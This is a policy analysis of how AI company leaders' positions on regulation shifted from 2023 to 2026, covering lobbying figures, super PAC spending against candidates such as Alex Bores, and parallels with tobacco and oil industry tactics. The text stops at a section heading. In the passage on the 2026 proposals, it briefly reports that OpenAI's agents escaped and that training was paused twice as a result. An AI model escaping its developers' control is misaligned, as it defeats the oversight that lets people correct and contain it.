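Elon Musk signed the pause letter in March 2023, the month he incorporated his AI company, xAI. He called for a federal "referee" that September. In August 2024 he supported SB 1047, even though it would probably have covered xAI's models. xAI's 2026 lawsuits against Colorado and Minnesota concerned discrimination and fake nude images, so they don't show that Musk had changed his mind about catastrophic risk.

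| Leader | Position in 2023 | Position in 2024 and 2025 | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | A licence for the most capable models | Against SB 1047 and prior approval; for one "light touch" federal framework | Less regulation |
| Smith | A licence for the most capable models | Against pre-approval; for federal leadership on safety | Less regulation |
| Amodei | Compulsory tests before release | For transparency laws, with cautious support for SB 1047 | Milder rules |
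| Hassabis | International oversight | International oversight | Little change |
| Zuckerberg | Against limits on open models | Against limits on open models | Little change |
| Musk | A pause and a federal referee | For SB 1047 | Little change |

### Four explanations and what each predicts

Company leaders may have changed their positions on regulation because they learned something about the danger of AI, vague ideas became bills, competition from China grew, or Trump won the 2024 election.

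| Explanation | Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence that AI is less dangerous | Leaders cite it, and ask for less whoever is in power | Neither Altman nor Smith cited any at the 2025 hearing |
| Bills became concrete | Leaders support regulation in general and oppose particular texts as they appear | OpenAI resisted parts of the EU AI Act in 2022 and 2023, and SB 1047 in 2024 |
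| Competition with China | Positions shift after DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025 | Companies spoke more about China, but OpenAI had already opposed SB 1047 |
| The 2024 election | What companies tell Washington changes from November 2024, for many companies at once | The change was visible by March 2025 |

The first explanation is the weakest, because OpenAI's own findings suggested that the risk a licence was meant to reduce had grown. In February 2025 it reported that its models were close to being able to help novices make known biological threats. Altman's written statement shows that he also thought AGI was near. Someone can believe that the danger has grown and still oppose a licence, if the licence would do little to reduce the danger or would do greater harm. But that argument requires evidence about the licence, and Altman offered none.

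The only harm from regulation he described in any detail was in Europe. He told Senator Eric Schmitt that OpenAI staff joked about launching products everywhere except the EU, because releasing a model there involved a long process, and that Europeans might end up "some number of months behind". The delays he had seen did hurt users, but they probably had causes other than the AI Act, such as privacy law. The Act's duties on general-purpose models began three months after the hearing and do not include government approval before release.

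The second explanation fits the early record well. On 24 May 2023, eight days after he had asked the Senate for a licensing agency, Altman said that OpenAI might leave the EU. The election and DeepSeek's R1 came too late to explain that statement. A year later, on the All-In podcast, he still favoured an international agency that would test the most powerful systems, but he was already worried about regulators going too far. OpenAI sent its letter opposing SB 1047 in August 2024, eleven weeks before the election and five months before R1.

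The 2025 testimony is harder to explain as a response to specific bills. Schatz said at the hearing that he knew of nobody on his side of the committee who was proposing European-style prior approval. Altman was therefore attacking a policy that had no prominent sponsor in the room, and the closest proposal was his own from 2023. He did face bills in the states, and he told Senator Cynthia Lummis that complying with 50 sets of rules would slow the company down.

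Altman played down DeepSeek's competitive importance. When Cruz asked how important it was, he replied, "Not a huge deal," although OpenAI's March submission had relied on it heavily. DeepSeek could still have given companies a useful example for a position they already held. Competition with China does not necessarily lead companies to oppose regulation. In 2023 Altman agreed with Graham that China was doing AI research, and concluded that controls needed to have global effect. In 2025 Anthropic cited DeepSeek to ask for more government testing.

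The election best explains the change in tone. Trump cancelled President Biden's executive order on AI on taking office and then invited companies to propose an action plan. Platformer found that the word "safety" appeared once each in OpenAI's and Google's submissions and never in Meta's. Anthropic used it only in the name of the government's AI Safety Institute and presented the dangers of AI as national security issues. Anthropic changed its vocabulary for the new administration but still wanted the government to test models.

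However, the election does not fully explain the change in companies' positions in Washington. Microsoft was already retreating from licensing a few days before the vote, when Smith and the founders of Andreessen Horowitz published a joint statement on AI policy that favoured rules against misuse over new bureaucracy, although companies may have been preparing for a Trump victory.

Most likely, real bills made OpenAI more wary of regulation from 2023 onwards, and the election later made it easier and more useful to say so. Two kinds of evidence would help separate these influences, but neither is public. If Altman had told European officials in May 2025 that he still wanted licences, that would suggest he was adapting to his audience in Washington. If OpenAI's internal papers from 2024 estimated that licensing would cause long delays, that would support the view that the company had changed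 its mind about the drawbacks of licensing.

### Marcus's reading and the charitable ones

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who testified beside Altman in 2023, gives the harshest interpretation. In *Two Years Ago Today in AI History*, Marcus (2025) says he believed Altman at the time and probably should not have. He now thinks Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room" and tells people what they want to hear. He points out that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU AI Act while Altman was asking the Senate for regulation.

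The positions were less contradictory than Marcus suggests, though the dates do overlap. OpenAI objected in Europe to a high-risk label for systems such as GPT-3, while Altman had told Hirono that licences were for much more powerful systems, so a person could hold both views.

Marcus makes a better case on copyright. In 2023 Altman told Senator Marsha Blackburn that creators "deserve control over how their creations are used". By March 2025 OpenAI was asking the White House to protect training on copyrighted work without permission. But Altman had promised little in 2023. When Blackburn asked him to commit not to train models on artists' work without their consent, he replied that the music system she had mentioned was not a product.

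Marcus also says that Altman told the Senate he had no equity in OpenAI without mentioning an indirect stake through Y Combinator, which Altman used to run. That omission has no bearing on whether a licensing agency was a good idea in 2023 or a bad one in 2025. Marcus also writes that Altman was trying to block regulation "at every turn", but he leaves out Altman's answers to Senators Klobuchar and Schatz.

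A more charitable reading is that Altman always wanted light rules for current AI and strict ones for something much more powerful. The answer to Hirono supports this, as does OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), which argued for little extra regulation of AI at its present level but said nobody should deploy superintelligence without being able to control it. But in May 2025 Altman expected AGI within four years and asked Congress for nothing to prepare for it, which weakens this reading.

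He may also have changed his position after watching legislators at work. The early drafts of SB 1047 had real faults, and anyone who had read them might trust a future licensing agency less. That would be a respectable reason, and it is close to what he told Schatz. He would have been more convincing if he had named a provision and explained how his own proposal could avoid the same fault.

### The proposals of 2026

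In 2026 OpenAI began asking for stronger limits again. Fortune (2026) reported in April that critics called its latest policy ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". Soribel Feliz, a former Senate adviser on AI policy, gave OpenAI credit for writing the ideas down but said most had been under discussion since ChatGPT appeared.

The ideas became more specific in June, when Altman and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, set out a plan for the company in *Built for broad benefit* (2026). The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want* that they wanted an international body that could slow AI development, and that Anthropic had called a few days earlier for an option to pause. Altman and Pachocki expected AI that does AI research to determine the pace of progress within a few years. Unlike Altman's answers in 2025, this reason is connected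 to the target risk, but it is a forecast.

*OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by Deccan Chronicle on 23 November, reported that Pachocki had suggested basing industry limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts the next piece of text. A model that always gives the correct next word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, and improving to one in eight lowers its perplexity to 8. A capability limit would therefore set a minimum perplexity, and no developer's model could go below it until the developer had shown that its safeguards were good enough.

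A week later Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each increase (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, quotes their reasoning that even perfectly aligned AI might be "beyond our control" if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limits would loosen as safety techniques and human abilities improved. Altman and Brockman also wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future.

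This is close to the principle behind Altman's 2023 proposal, that developers should have to meet safety standards before releasing more powerful systems. The main difference is that in 2023 he wanted an agency to enforce the standards, with the power to take away a company's licence. In 2026 he and Brockman addressed their proposal to the other developers, and an agreement among companies binds only those that join and comply.

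Anthropic proposed a law that autumn, but a fairly mild one. On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress. According to The Next Web, evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by convincing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the bill weaker than the main one already before Congress. It would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

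The bill went further than California's SB 53, which Anthropic had endorsed a year earlier, because SB 53 gives nobody the power to block a model. But it fell well short of what Amodei had asked for in 2023, when he wanted developers to prove a model safe before release. Under the bill, the government would have to prove a model dangerous, possibly in a hurry and with less information than the developer had.

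These proposals are hard to explain by commercial interest alone. A limit on capability could prevent OpenAI from selling its best future models. The company had also paused some of its own training twice that year after its agents escaped, which delayed its work while its rivals continued theirs. Trump still opposed regulation in September, so OpenAI was not just telling the White House what it wanted to hear. The escapes were new evidence about the target risk, and a company that took such evidence seriously would probably ask for stricter limits. But the escapes cannot be the whole explanation, because Altman and Pachocki published their June plan before OpenAI disclosed the first one in July.

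The companies may still have commercial motives. A shared limit hurts a company much less than stopping alone, because its rivals have to stop too. A voluntary agreement might also persuade senators that the federal government did not need the power to block models. Anthropic could prefer a mild federal law to a strict one, or to a growing number of state laws.

Critics can explain any position a company takes as self-interest after the fact. They can call support for strict rules an attempt to hold back rivals, and support for weak rules an attempt to avoid costs. To test the self-interest theory, they would have to say in advance what a self-interested company would refuse to do. They might predict, for example, that OpenAI will oppose any bill that makes its proposed limits compulsory, or that Anthropic will oppose letting the government block models without first going to court. If the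 companies then supported such bills, that would be evidence against the theory.

On 4 December Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, offered to work with OpenAI on limits but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also thought a limit based on perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, the kind of training that OpenAI had paused in August.

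## Lobbying spending and political action committees

Companies can pay lobbyists to argue against rules they oppose, and from 2025 AI companies, their executives and their investors also paid for a great deal of election advertising. Critics often cite the sums as evidence that the industry argues in bad faith or has bought Congress. US disclosure laws make much of the spending public, but not most of the information needed to support either conclusion.

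### What lobbying reports leave out

Organizations that lobby the federal government must regularly report how much they spent and which subjects they raised, but not how much they spent on each subject. Meta spent $7.1 million in the first quarter of 2026. According to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026), it lobbied on privacy, encryption, children's online safety and copyright as well as AI, so AI's share could be most of the total or very little. The figure of €151 million a year for technology lobbying in the EU also doesn't show how much was spent on AI.

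Tanglis and O'Grady (2026) counted people instead in *Generative Influence*, searching lobbying reports for mentions of AI, self-driving vehicles or data centres. They wrote the study for Public Citizen, a consumer group that wants stricter rules on AI.

| Year | Federal lobbyists on AI issues | Share of all federal lobbyists |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 1,332 | 11% |
| 2023 | 2,210 | 17% |
| 2024 | 3,101 | 24% |
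| 2025 | 3,570 | 26% |

The US Chamber of Commerce had the most AI lobbyists in 2025, with 91, followed by Microsoft with 63 and Meta with 55. Andreessen Horowitz had 42, and Walmart, Netflix and the American Hospital Association each had about 30. Most of these lobbyists also work on other issues, and someone who raised AI once in the year counts as much as someone who worked on nothing else. The count also does not distinguish a developer's lobbyist opposing a safety test from a hospital lobbyist asking how insurers will pay for AI scans.

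The study shows that legislators hear mostly from business, since companies and their trade groups accounted for 82% of the hirings. Tanglis and O'Grady also write that the surge in lobbying has "effectively throttled federal regulation of AI", but their figures can't establish that. Congress also passed no general AI law when few people lobbied on the subject, and organizations hire lobbyists when they expect bills, so the bills may have caused the lobbying.

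OpenSecrets, which tracks money in politics, found that 458 organizations lobbied on AI in 2023 and 648 in 2024, a rise of 41%. Many reports wrongly gave the rise as 141%, because 648 is 141% of 458.

Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead* estimated that outside lobbying firms earned almost $130 million from AI-related work in 2025. This total may count a client's whole fee even if AI was only one of several subjects, which makes it too high, but it also leaves out spending on the lobbyists that companies employ directly. Consultants who advise on strategy without registering as lobbyists don't appear in any of these figures.

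Lobbying spending rose quickly at the newer developers. OpenAI spent $1 million in the first quarter of 2026, up from $560,000 a year earlier, and Anthropic spent $1.6 million, up from $360,000. Nvidia, which lobbied on export controls, kept its spending steady. These sums are small compared with what older technology companies spend. According to a count by the non-profit Issue One, cited in WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and Nvidia together spent $50.9 million on lobbying in 2025.

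Anthropic outspent OpenAI on lobbying, even though Anthropic wanted more regulation. Much of the increase in Anthropic's spending may have been unrelated to safety laws, since its filing lists military procurement and supply-chain risk, the subjects of its dispute with the Pentagon. Either way, a company's lobbying total is a poor measure of how strongly it opposes regulation.

Opponents of the AI companies also lobby. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, and a society of composers and publishers paid them more than Anthropic did, by Bloomberg Government's count. Mitch Glazier, who runs the recording industry's association, says that weaker copyright protection would give away American intellectual property to the rest of the world. OpenAI made nearly the opposite argument, warning that strict copyright would make America lose the AI race.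 Glazier offers no more evidence for his claim than OpenAI did for its own.

### Leading the Future and the missing millions

Leading the Future, launched in August 2025, is a super PAC, a US political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give money to candidates. Its largest donors are Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, their firm, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna. In its mission statement, which is almost a list of risk-risk arguments, the group opposes policies that stifle innovation, help China gain superiority in AI or delay AI's benefits. It supports candidates in both parties who want national AI rules instead of state ones.

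Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a super PAC that the cryptocurrency industry used in the 2024 elections. The Intercept (2026) reports that Andreessen Horowitz also funds Fairshake, as do two crypto companies in which the firm has invested. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, describes the model as amassing a huge reserve of money, punishing candidates who favour strict rules and rewarding friendly ones in either party. Leading the Future accordingly has a Democratic arm, Think Big, and a Republican one, American Mission, as well as a non-profit arm, Build American AI, which doesn't have to name its donors.

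In January 2026 Leading the Future announced that its network had raised $125 million in the second half of 2025, but its federal filings showed much less.

| | Announced for the whole network | In the super PACs' filings |
|---|---|---|
| Raised in 2025 | $125 million | $50.8 million |
| Cash left at the end of the year | $70 million | $49.6 million |
| Difference | $55 million | $1.2 million |

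The filings reported in Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026) cover only the super PACs. The announcement also included non-profit groups, according to NOTUS (2026), so the two totals don't contradict each other. But if the network had already received $125 million and had $70 million left, its non-profits must have spent more than $50 million in about five months. It seems likelier that donors had promised part of the $125 million but not yet paid it.

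Later reports don't settle how much Leading the Future raised. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) reported in November that filings showed $125 million in donations, and that the group had paid out about $52 million. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reported that it finished the campaign with just over $20 million. Together, the spending and the remaining balance total about $72 million, close to the $75 million that WYSU said the group had raised by July. Around $50 million of the announced total therefore seems never to have passed through the super PAC. It may have gone to Build American AI, or donors may not have paid it.

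The filings can also obscure where money goes. In May 2026 the Campaign Legal Center, which campaigns for stricter election rules, complained to the Federal Election Commission about Think Big and American Mission. Bloomberg Government's *AI Super PACs Are Improperly Hiding Payments, FEC Complaint Says* (2026) reports the allegation that each group sent more than 90% of its spending to two Delaware companies. The companies registered on the same day and gave mail centres as their addresses. If the complaint is right, the public can see which candidate an advertisement supported but not who made it.

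### Meta's committees and Public First

Meta set up its own committees instead of relying on Leading the Future. In 2025 it created Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, and the American Technology Excellence Project for state races elsewhere. The Texas Tribune found that a Meta-backed committee had spent more than $1.2 million on state primaries in Texas, where Meta owns data centres and officials disagree about whether to limit new ones. Meta and Google also jointly funded a committee for California's legislative elections. State races are a sensible target for a company that objects to state laws, and a million dollars has much more effect in them than in a US Senate race.

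The rival network, Public First, supports stronger safeguards and opposes blocking state laws without an adequate federal replacement. Brad Carson, a former Democratic congressman, helped found it. Its central non-profit, Public First Action, funds a Democratic super PAC (Jobs and Democracy), a Republican one (Defending Our Values) and a third that backs both parties. Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026 and had given $40 million by November. Dario Amodei gave $1 million of his own money to one of the super PACs.

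Sledge reports that Anthropic barred the use of its gifts for election campaigns. The condition probably makes little practical difference, because if Anthropic pays for Public First Action's other work, the group can spend more of its other donors' money on elections. Public First Action passed about $24 million to its super PACs. It doesn't have to disclose its donors, so outsiders can't check how it kept the money separate. Its network wants AI companies to be more transparent but, like its opponent, uses a non-profit that can keep its donors secret.

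Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in contributions from AI developers, their executives and their investors before the election. That total includes money on both sides, so it is not the amount spent against regulation.

### Alex Bores and the primaries

Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act, the state's law on frontier developers. Bores ran in the Democratic primary for a Manhattan congressional seat on 23 June 2026. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million to support him, and a super PAC belonging to the crypto investor Chris Larsen spent another $3.3 million.

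Bores came second. In his concession statement, he blamed oligarchs who had spent "over $10 million" to make an example of him. He did not mention that the AI money on his side was more than twice Leading the Future's.

The winner, Micah Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a moratorium on data centres, so if Leading the Future wanted one fewer supporter of AI safety laws in Congress, it did not achieve that. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for such laws, told Axios in *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* that Bores had been polling in single digits until the super PAC attacked him, and that the backlash brought him close to winning. That may be partly true, but newcomers in crowded races usually start low, and $15 million of advertising in his favour presumably also helped.

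The money probably mattered more in races that drew less attention. American Mission spent about $747,000 by late February on Chris Gober, a Republican running for an open seat in Texas, and paid for nearly half of all advertising supporting him. Gober and two other Texas Republicans backed by American Mission won their nominations. In a safe district, the primary largely decides who goes to Congress, and voters who know little about any of the candidates may be easier to sway. Nobody can tell whether Gober would have won without the group's spending.

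Altogether the two networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, according to Sledge, and $21.3 million of that went on Bores.

### The November results

By the general election, the networks had become much more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of AI groups' spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

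It spent heavily on only one competitive race, for South Carolina's Senate seat, and its candidate, the Republican Darline Graham, lost to Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline." Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million on Graham according to Stan, or $4.1 million according to White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*. The table adds some of the smaller expenditures that White lists.

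| Race | AI money | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.1 million to $4.8 million for Graham (Republican), from Leading the Future | Lost |
| North Carolina, 1st District | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican) in her primary, from Leading the Future | Won the primary, lost in November |
| Alabama, 2nd District | $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Won the primary, lost in November |
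| Colorado, 8th District | $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican), from Public First | Evans lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | $263,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) in his primary, from Public First | Won both |

The results followed party more closely than AI policy. Democrats won control of Congress, and most of the Republicans whom either network had backed in close races lost. Neither Public First's defeat in Alabama nor Leading the Future's in South Carolina shows whether voters supported safety rules. On the same day, voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, which is much clearer evidence of public opinion, but about data centres rather than safety rules.

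White reports that in the 12 competitive races called by the following morning, AI and crypto super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side. About $64 million of that was crypto money spent on the Ohio Senate race, so the total is weak evidence about AI.

Win rates can overstate a committee's influence. Fairshake claimed success in about 92% of its races, but White found in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was already the favourite and only 10 of the 18 competitive races. A committee can raise its win rate by giving small sums to likely winners. Leading the Future's spending on safe seats would have the same effect, though it may also earn the goodwill of legislators who will be in Congress for years.

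### What the advertisements said

An early advertisement against Bores made a risk-risk argument, warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules and crush innovation. It passes the first of the five checks because it named a law and a way the law could do harm, but it gave no evidence of how large the harm would be.

Other advertisements against Bores dropped the subject. According to the newsletter *The Influence Machine*, they attacked him for helping the immigration service deport people through his work at Palantir, a data company. Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of Palantir, is one of Leading the Future's donors.

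Most of the advertising elsewhere was not about AI policy. Koltai examined more than 300 online video campaigns from the two networks and found that they often did not mention AI. Leading the Future paid for both a Think Big advertisement that praised a Democrat in Utah because he "fought back against MAGA" and an American Mission advertisement that called Gober a "MAGA warrior". The closest the Gober advertisement came to an argument about AI was a line about investing in technology to "defeat China". Public First's super PACs also ran advertisements that were friendly or hostile to Trump depending on the audience.

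Ryan Cooper of The American Prospect, quoted by Common Dreams, expected nearly all of Leading the Future's messages to be dishonest. He argued that groups with an unpopular cause attack their enemies on some other pretext. Unpopularity may well be part of the reason the group's advertisements avoided AI, but Public First also avoided the subject, even though most Americans share its view that AI needs more rules. Both networks probably found that voters cared more about Trump and the cost of living. An advertisement that praises a candidate's record on drug prices can also be accurate, but voters can't use it to judge the donors' reasons for paying for it.

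Build American AI made the China argument directly, through social media influencers. WIRED (2026) obtained sample scripts, including one in which a parent has "just learned" that China is trying to beat the United States in AI, and worries that it could then obtain her children's data and take American jobs. It ends with "I'm Team USA!!!" The script fails the first two checks because it names no restriction and so does not show how one would help China. It is also far cruder than what OpenAI told the White House. Many influencers do not say who is paying them, so followers could not easily discount the message.

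Candidates themselves talked more readily about AI's drawbacks. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups had spent more than $45 million since January on advertisements mentioning data centres. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 races with advertisements critical of the technology industry, including one that attacked Buckhout for accepting an AI super PAC's support. Tech Oversight, which openly sides with the Democrats, thinks so many campaigns would not have paid for this message unless their polling showed it worked. The advertisements are reasonable evidence that voters disliked data centres and technology companies' influence, but not of what a safety law would do. The most common themes were living costs and corruption.

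### Sincerity and influence

The size of these donations shows that the donors thought the policy important, but not what motivated them. Giving $25 million would make sense for Andreessen if he believes that slowing AI kills people, but also if he cares only about his firm's investments. Similarly, Anthropic might have given $40 million because it fears a catastrophe or because it hopes that rules will burden its rivals.

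A group's choice of targets is more informative. Leading the Future objected to Bores because of the RAISE Act, but it did not run a comparable campaign against Lasher, who had co-sponsored the law. A group worried only about the law's effects should have objected to both. The difference fits the view White gave NPR, that the super PACs mainly wanted to send a message to other candidates, since Bores was the better-known target. But Bores had also done more than Lasher to write the law, and a committee cannot campaign against everyone it opposes.

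Brockman's position is harder to make sense of. He joined Altman in proposing limits on AI capability, yet he was one of the largest donors to Leading the Future, which had spent $8.1 million against a co-author of the RAISE Act, a much milder restriction. He could reply that he objects to state laws, not safeguards, and Josh Vlasto, a co-founder of the group, says it wants a national framework with "strong and smart guardrails". The group could make that more believable by naming the guardrails and backing a candidate who would vote for them.

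The political scientists and campaign finance experts who spoke to The Texas Tribune disagreed about how much influence the money would have. Paul Jorgensen said it would "absolutely" affect what Congress does. Brian Roberts thought the super PACs were mostly electing people who already agreed with them, and noted that new members have little say over which policies the House adopts. Both could be right, since electing sympathetic candidates can itself change what Congress does.

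By early December 2026, Leading the Future had not obtained the national law it wanted. The proposals before Congress had become stricter during the year the group spent most of its money, and Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Filings cannot show, however, whether Congress would have acted faster or more strictly without the spending.

The same difficulty applies to individual legislators. *The Influence Machine* cites unnamed policy staff in Washington who claim that members of Congress are being advised not to support AI safety. Some politicians ignored such advice. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill, attacked AI super PACs in his campaign and won his race for the state Senate in June. Politicians who took the advice would be harder to find, because nobody has to report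 deciding not to introduce a bill.

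## The comparison with tobacco and fossil-fuel companies

Critics often say that AI companies copied their political methods from tobacco and oil companies. They are accusing AI companies of strategic framing, which means choosing arguments that serve their interests, whatever the evidence. Researchers could prove this charge against the tobacco companies because they eventually obtained the companies' private papers.

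### What the older industries did

In 1954 American cigarette companies ran a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in more than 400 newspapers. In it they called people's health their basic responsibility and promised to cooperate with those who protect it. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020) describes how the companies then set up a committee to pay for research, which by 1986 boasted of having spent more than $130 million on nearly 2,600 scientific papers. Lawyers usually chose the projects, and they refused any proposal that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. Most of the money went to work unrelated to tobacco's health effects, and some went to studies of other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds.

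According to *The Policy Dystopia Model* (Smith and McDaniel, 2016), a few thousand secret tobacco documents leaked in 1994, and the companies released millions more after a 1998 settlement with 46 states. The documents show that the companies knew more than they admitted. For example, *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites a 1989 planning document as evidence that companies knew their voluntary marketing codes were ineffective. The companies promoted the codes anyway, partly to avoid binding rules.

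*The Policy Dystopia Model* (Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore, 2016) analysed 65 papers on the tobacco industry's campaigns against taxes and marketing rules. It found that companies exaggerated the costs of a rule and denied its benefits. They also often warned that a rule would backfire, claiming that health warnings would turn cigarettes into "forbidden fruit" for the young and that plain packaging would make smoking cheaper by forcing brands to compete on price.

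The companies also concealed their role by working through others. Ulucanlar and colleagues identified at least 15 front groups, and *British American Tobacco ghost-wrote reports on tobacco advertising bans* describes reports that a trade association published without disclosing their named author's ties to the industry. Companies also warned that higher taxes would increase smuggling, which is plausible, but in the worst case R.J. Reynolds created both an anti-smuggling group and a company that maintained its own smuggling networks in Canada, and the industry then used the smuggling problem to get a tax rise reversed.

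Tobacco companies had more influence over state legislatures than over town councils, so they lobbied for state laws that stopped towns from passing stricter smoking rules. By the end of 2001, 18 states had such laws. *The Impact of State Preemption of Local Smoking Restrictions* (Mowery, Babb and colleagues, 2012) reports that the companies worried privately about cigarette sales but publicly asked, usually through other organizations, for a "level playing field" between businesses in different towns. The AI industry's complaint about a patchwork of state laws sounds similar but is a better argument, because a bar has to follow only one town's rules, while an AI company may sell the same software in all 50 states.

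The effect of tobacco preemption is hard to measure. States without preemption averaged 81 local smoking ordinances, compared with 35 in states with it, but the counts varied so much that the difference was not statistically significant. California alone had 706, and excluding it lowers the average for states without preemption to about 61. Mowery and colleagues did find that smokers in states with preemption were significantly less likely to support smoking bans.

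Oil companies used some of the same methods. *How Silicon Valley Uses Big Tobacco, Pharma, and Oil Tactics* (Jones and Sunderland, 2025) describes how Exxon paid newspapers in the 1970s and 1980s to print articles that played down the evidence for climate change. Exxon's own scientists had been forecasting global warming fairly accurately since the late 1970s. In the 1990s the Global Climate Coalition, which represented oil, coal and car companies, publicly questioned the science, although its technical advisers had told it in 1995 that the basic greenhouse effect was beyond dispute.

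### Hirschman's three objections

Warnings that a reform will backfire are much older than the tobacco industry. In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that opponents of reform had relied on three objections since the French Revolution: perversity, futility and jeopardy. Each can be written as a claim about the formula for judging a restriction.

| Objection | Claim about the formula | Example from the AI debate |
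|---|---|---|
| Perversity: the reform makes the problem worse | ΔT is below zero | A pause leads to a sudden and more dangerous jump in capability |
| Futility: the reform changes nothing | ΔT is about zero | AI is "math and code", so nobody can ban it |
| Jeopardy: the reform endangers something valuable | ΔC or B is large | Rules delay cures, or hand the lead to China |

Hirschman used "jeopardy" specifically for threats to earlier liberal reforms, so the closest match is the warning that enforcing a long ban on AI would lead to tyranny.

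The objection that a pause can't slow AI down can conflict with the objection that it would delay a cure, since a pause would delay a cure only by slowing AI down. Someone who makes both arguments has to say which developers the pause would stop and which it wouldn't.

An argument can fit one of Hirschman's types and still be correct. In an American Prospect article about his book, he advised reformers to take the objections seriously, because opponents are good at spotting a proposal's real dangers. He also warned reformers not to give the objections too much weight. When American officials were considering whether to deduct child support from absent fathers' wages, somebody circulated a long list of ways it could go wrong, such as fathers taking jobs off the books or moving to another state under a new name. Hirschman pointed out that being able to imagine such reactions is very little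 evidence of how common they will be. Likewise, a list of ways an AI pause might fail is very little evidence of how likely those failures are.

He found three matching habits among reformers, who claim that disaster will follow unless everyone acts at once, that history is on their side, and that their reform conflicts with nothing else of value. The first describes parts of the campaign for a pause, but anyone defending a law against catastrophes almost has to mention them, so the warnings are better judged by the evidence behind them. The second is more common among accelerationists, who think that thermodynamics favours their side. The third fits *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which claims that regulation need not involve sacrifice.

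Arguments that regulation backfires don't always favour industry. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose system and a specialist company that adapts it for a particular use. A weak safety standard that binds only the specialist can make the final product less safe, probably because the developer leaves safety work to the specialist. Suitable standards for both companies improve safety and performance. The result is theoretical and uses no data, but it counts against regulating only the uses of AI, which France, Germany and Italy proposed in 2023 after Mistral and others had lobbied them.

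### Counting capture in the news

*Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) lists 27 mechanisms by which AI companies can capture regulation, drawn partly from research on tobacco, oil and drug companies. The mechanisms range from lobbying and hiring former officials to breaking existing laws. The researchers looked for them in 100 news articles: 75 Reuters stories from around the time of three AI summits and the final negotiations on the EU AI Act, and 25 articles from a collection that experts had put together.

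The researchers found 249 instances of capture. Attempts to shape public debate were the most common kind, followed by breaking or stretching laws on privacy, copyright, competition and labour. In 49 of the articles, they also found arguments that they classed as justifications for capture. The most common argument, that regulation stifles innovation, appeared in 16% of all the articles, and complaints about red tape appeared in 15%.

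Two researchers labelled each article separately. Before comparing notes, they had chosen identical mechanisms for only 21 articles, at least one mechanism in common for another 44, and none in common for the remaining 35. They settled their disagreements by discussion and dropped any label they could not agree on. The procedure is reasonable, but a different pair might have counted far more or far fewer than 249.

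The choice of articles also mattered, since the experts had deliberately collected stories about capture.

| Share of articles that mention it | Experts' collection (25 articles) | Reuters (75 articles) |
|---|---|---|
| Lobbying | 40% | 3% |
| Officials moving to or from industry | 24% | 5% |
| "Regulation stifles innovation" | 24% | 13% |
| Red tape | 28% | 11% |

The Reuters figures are therefore the better guide to ordinary news coverage, though even they measure what journalists reported, not how often companies did these things.

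The researchers also did not test whether the arguments were true, which is a more basic limit. One of their categories is the complaint that rules are unclear or inconsistent, which European companies made about the AI Act in 2025 with good reason. Classifying that complaint as a justification for capture doesn't settle whether legislators should have listened. The study shows that the claim about innovation was common in coverage of AI policy, but not whether a particular rule would slow innovation.

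Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not show whether any mechanism changed a law, but they urge policymakers to treat capture as an emergency, which goes well beyond what 100 articles can support. They also wrongly write that President Trump banned state AI regulation, when he ordered lawsuits and funding conditions. The more cautious answers that Wei and colleagues got from policy experts are better evidence about influence, although their sample was also small.

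### Who pays for research on AI

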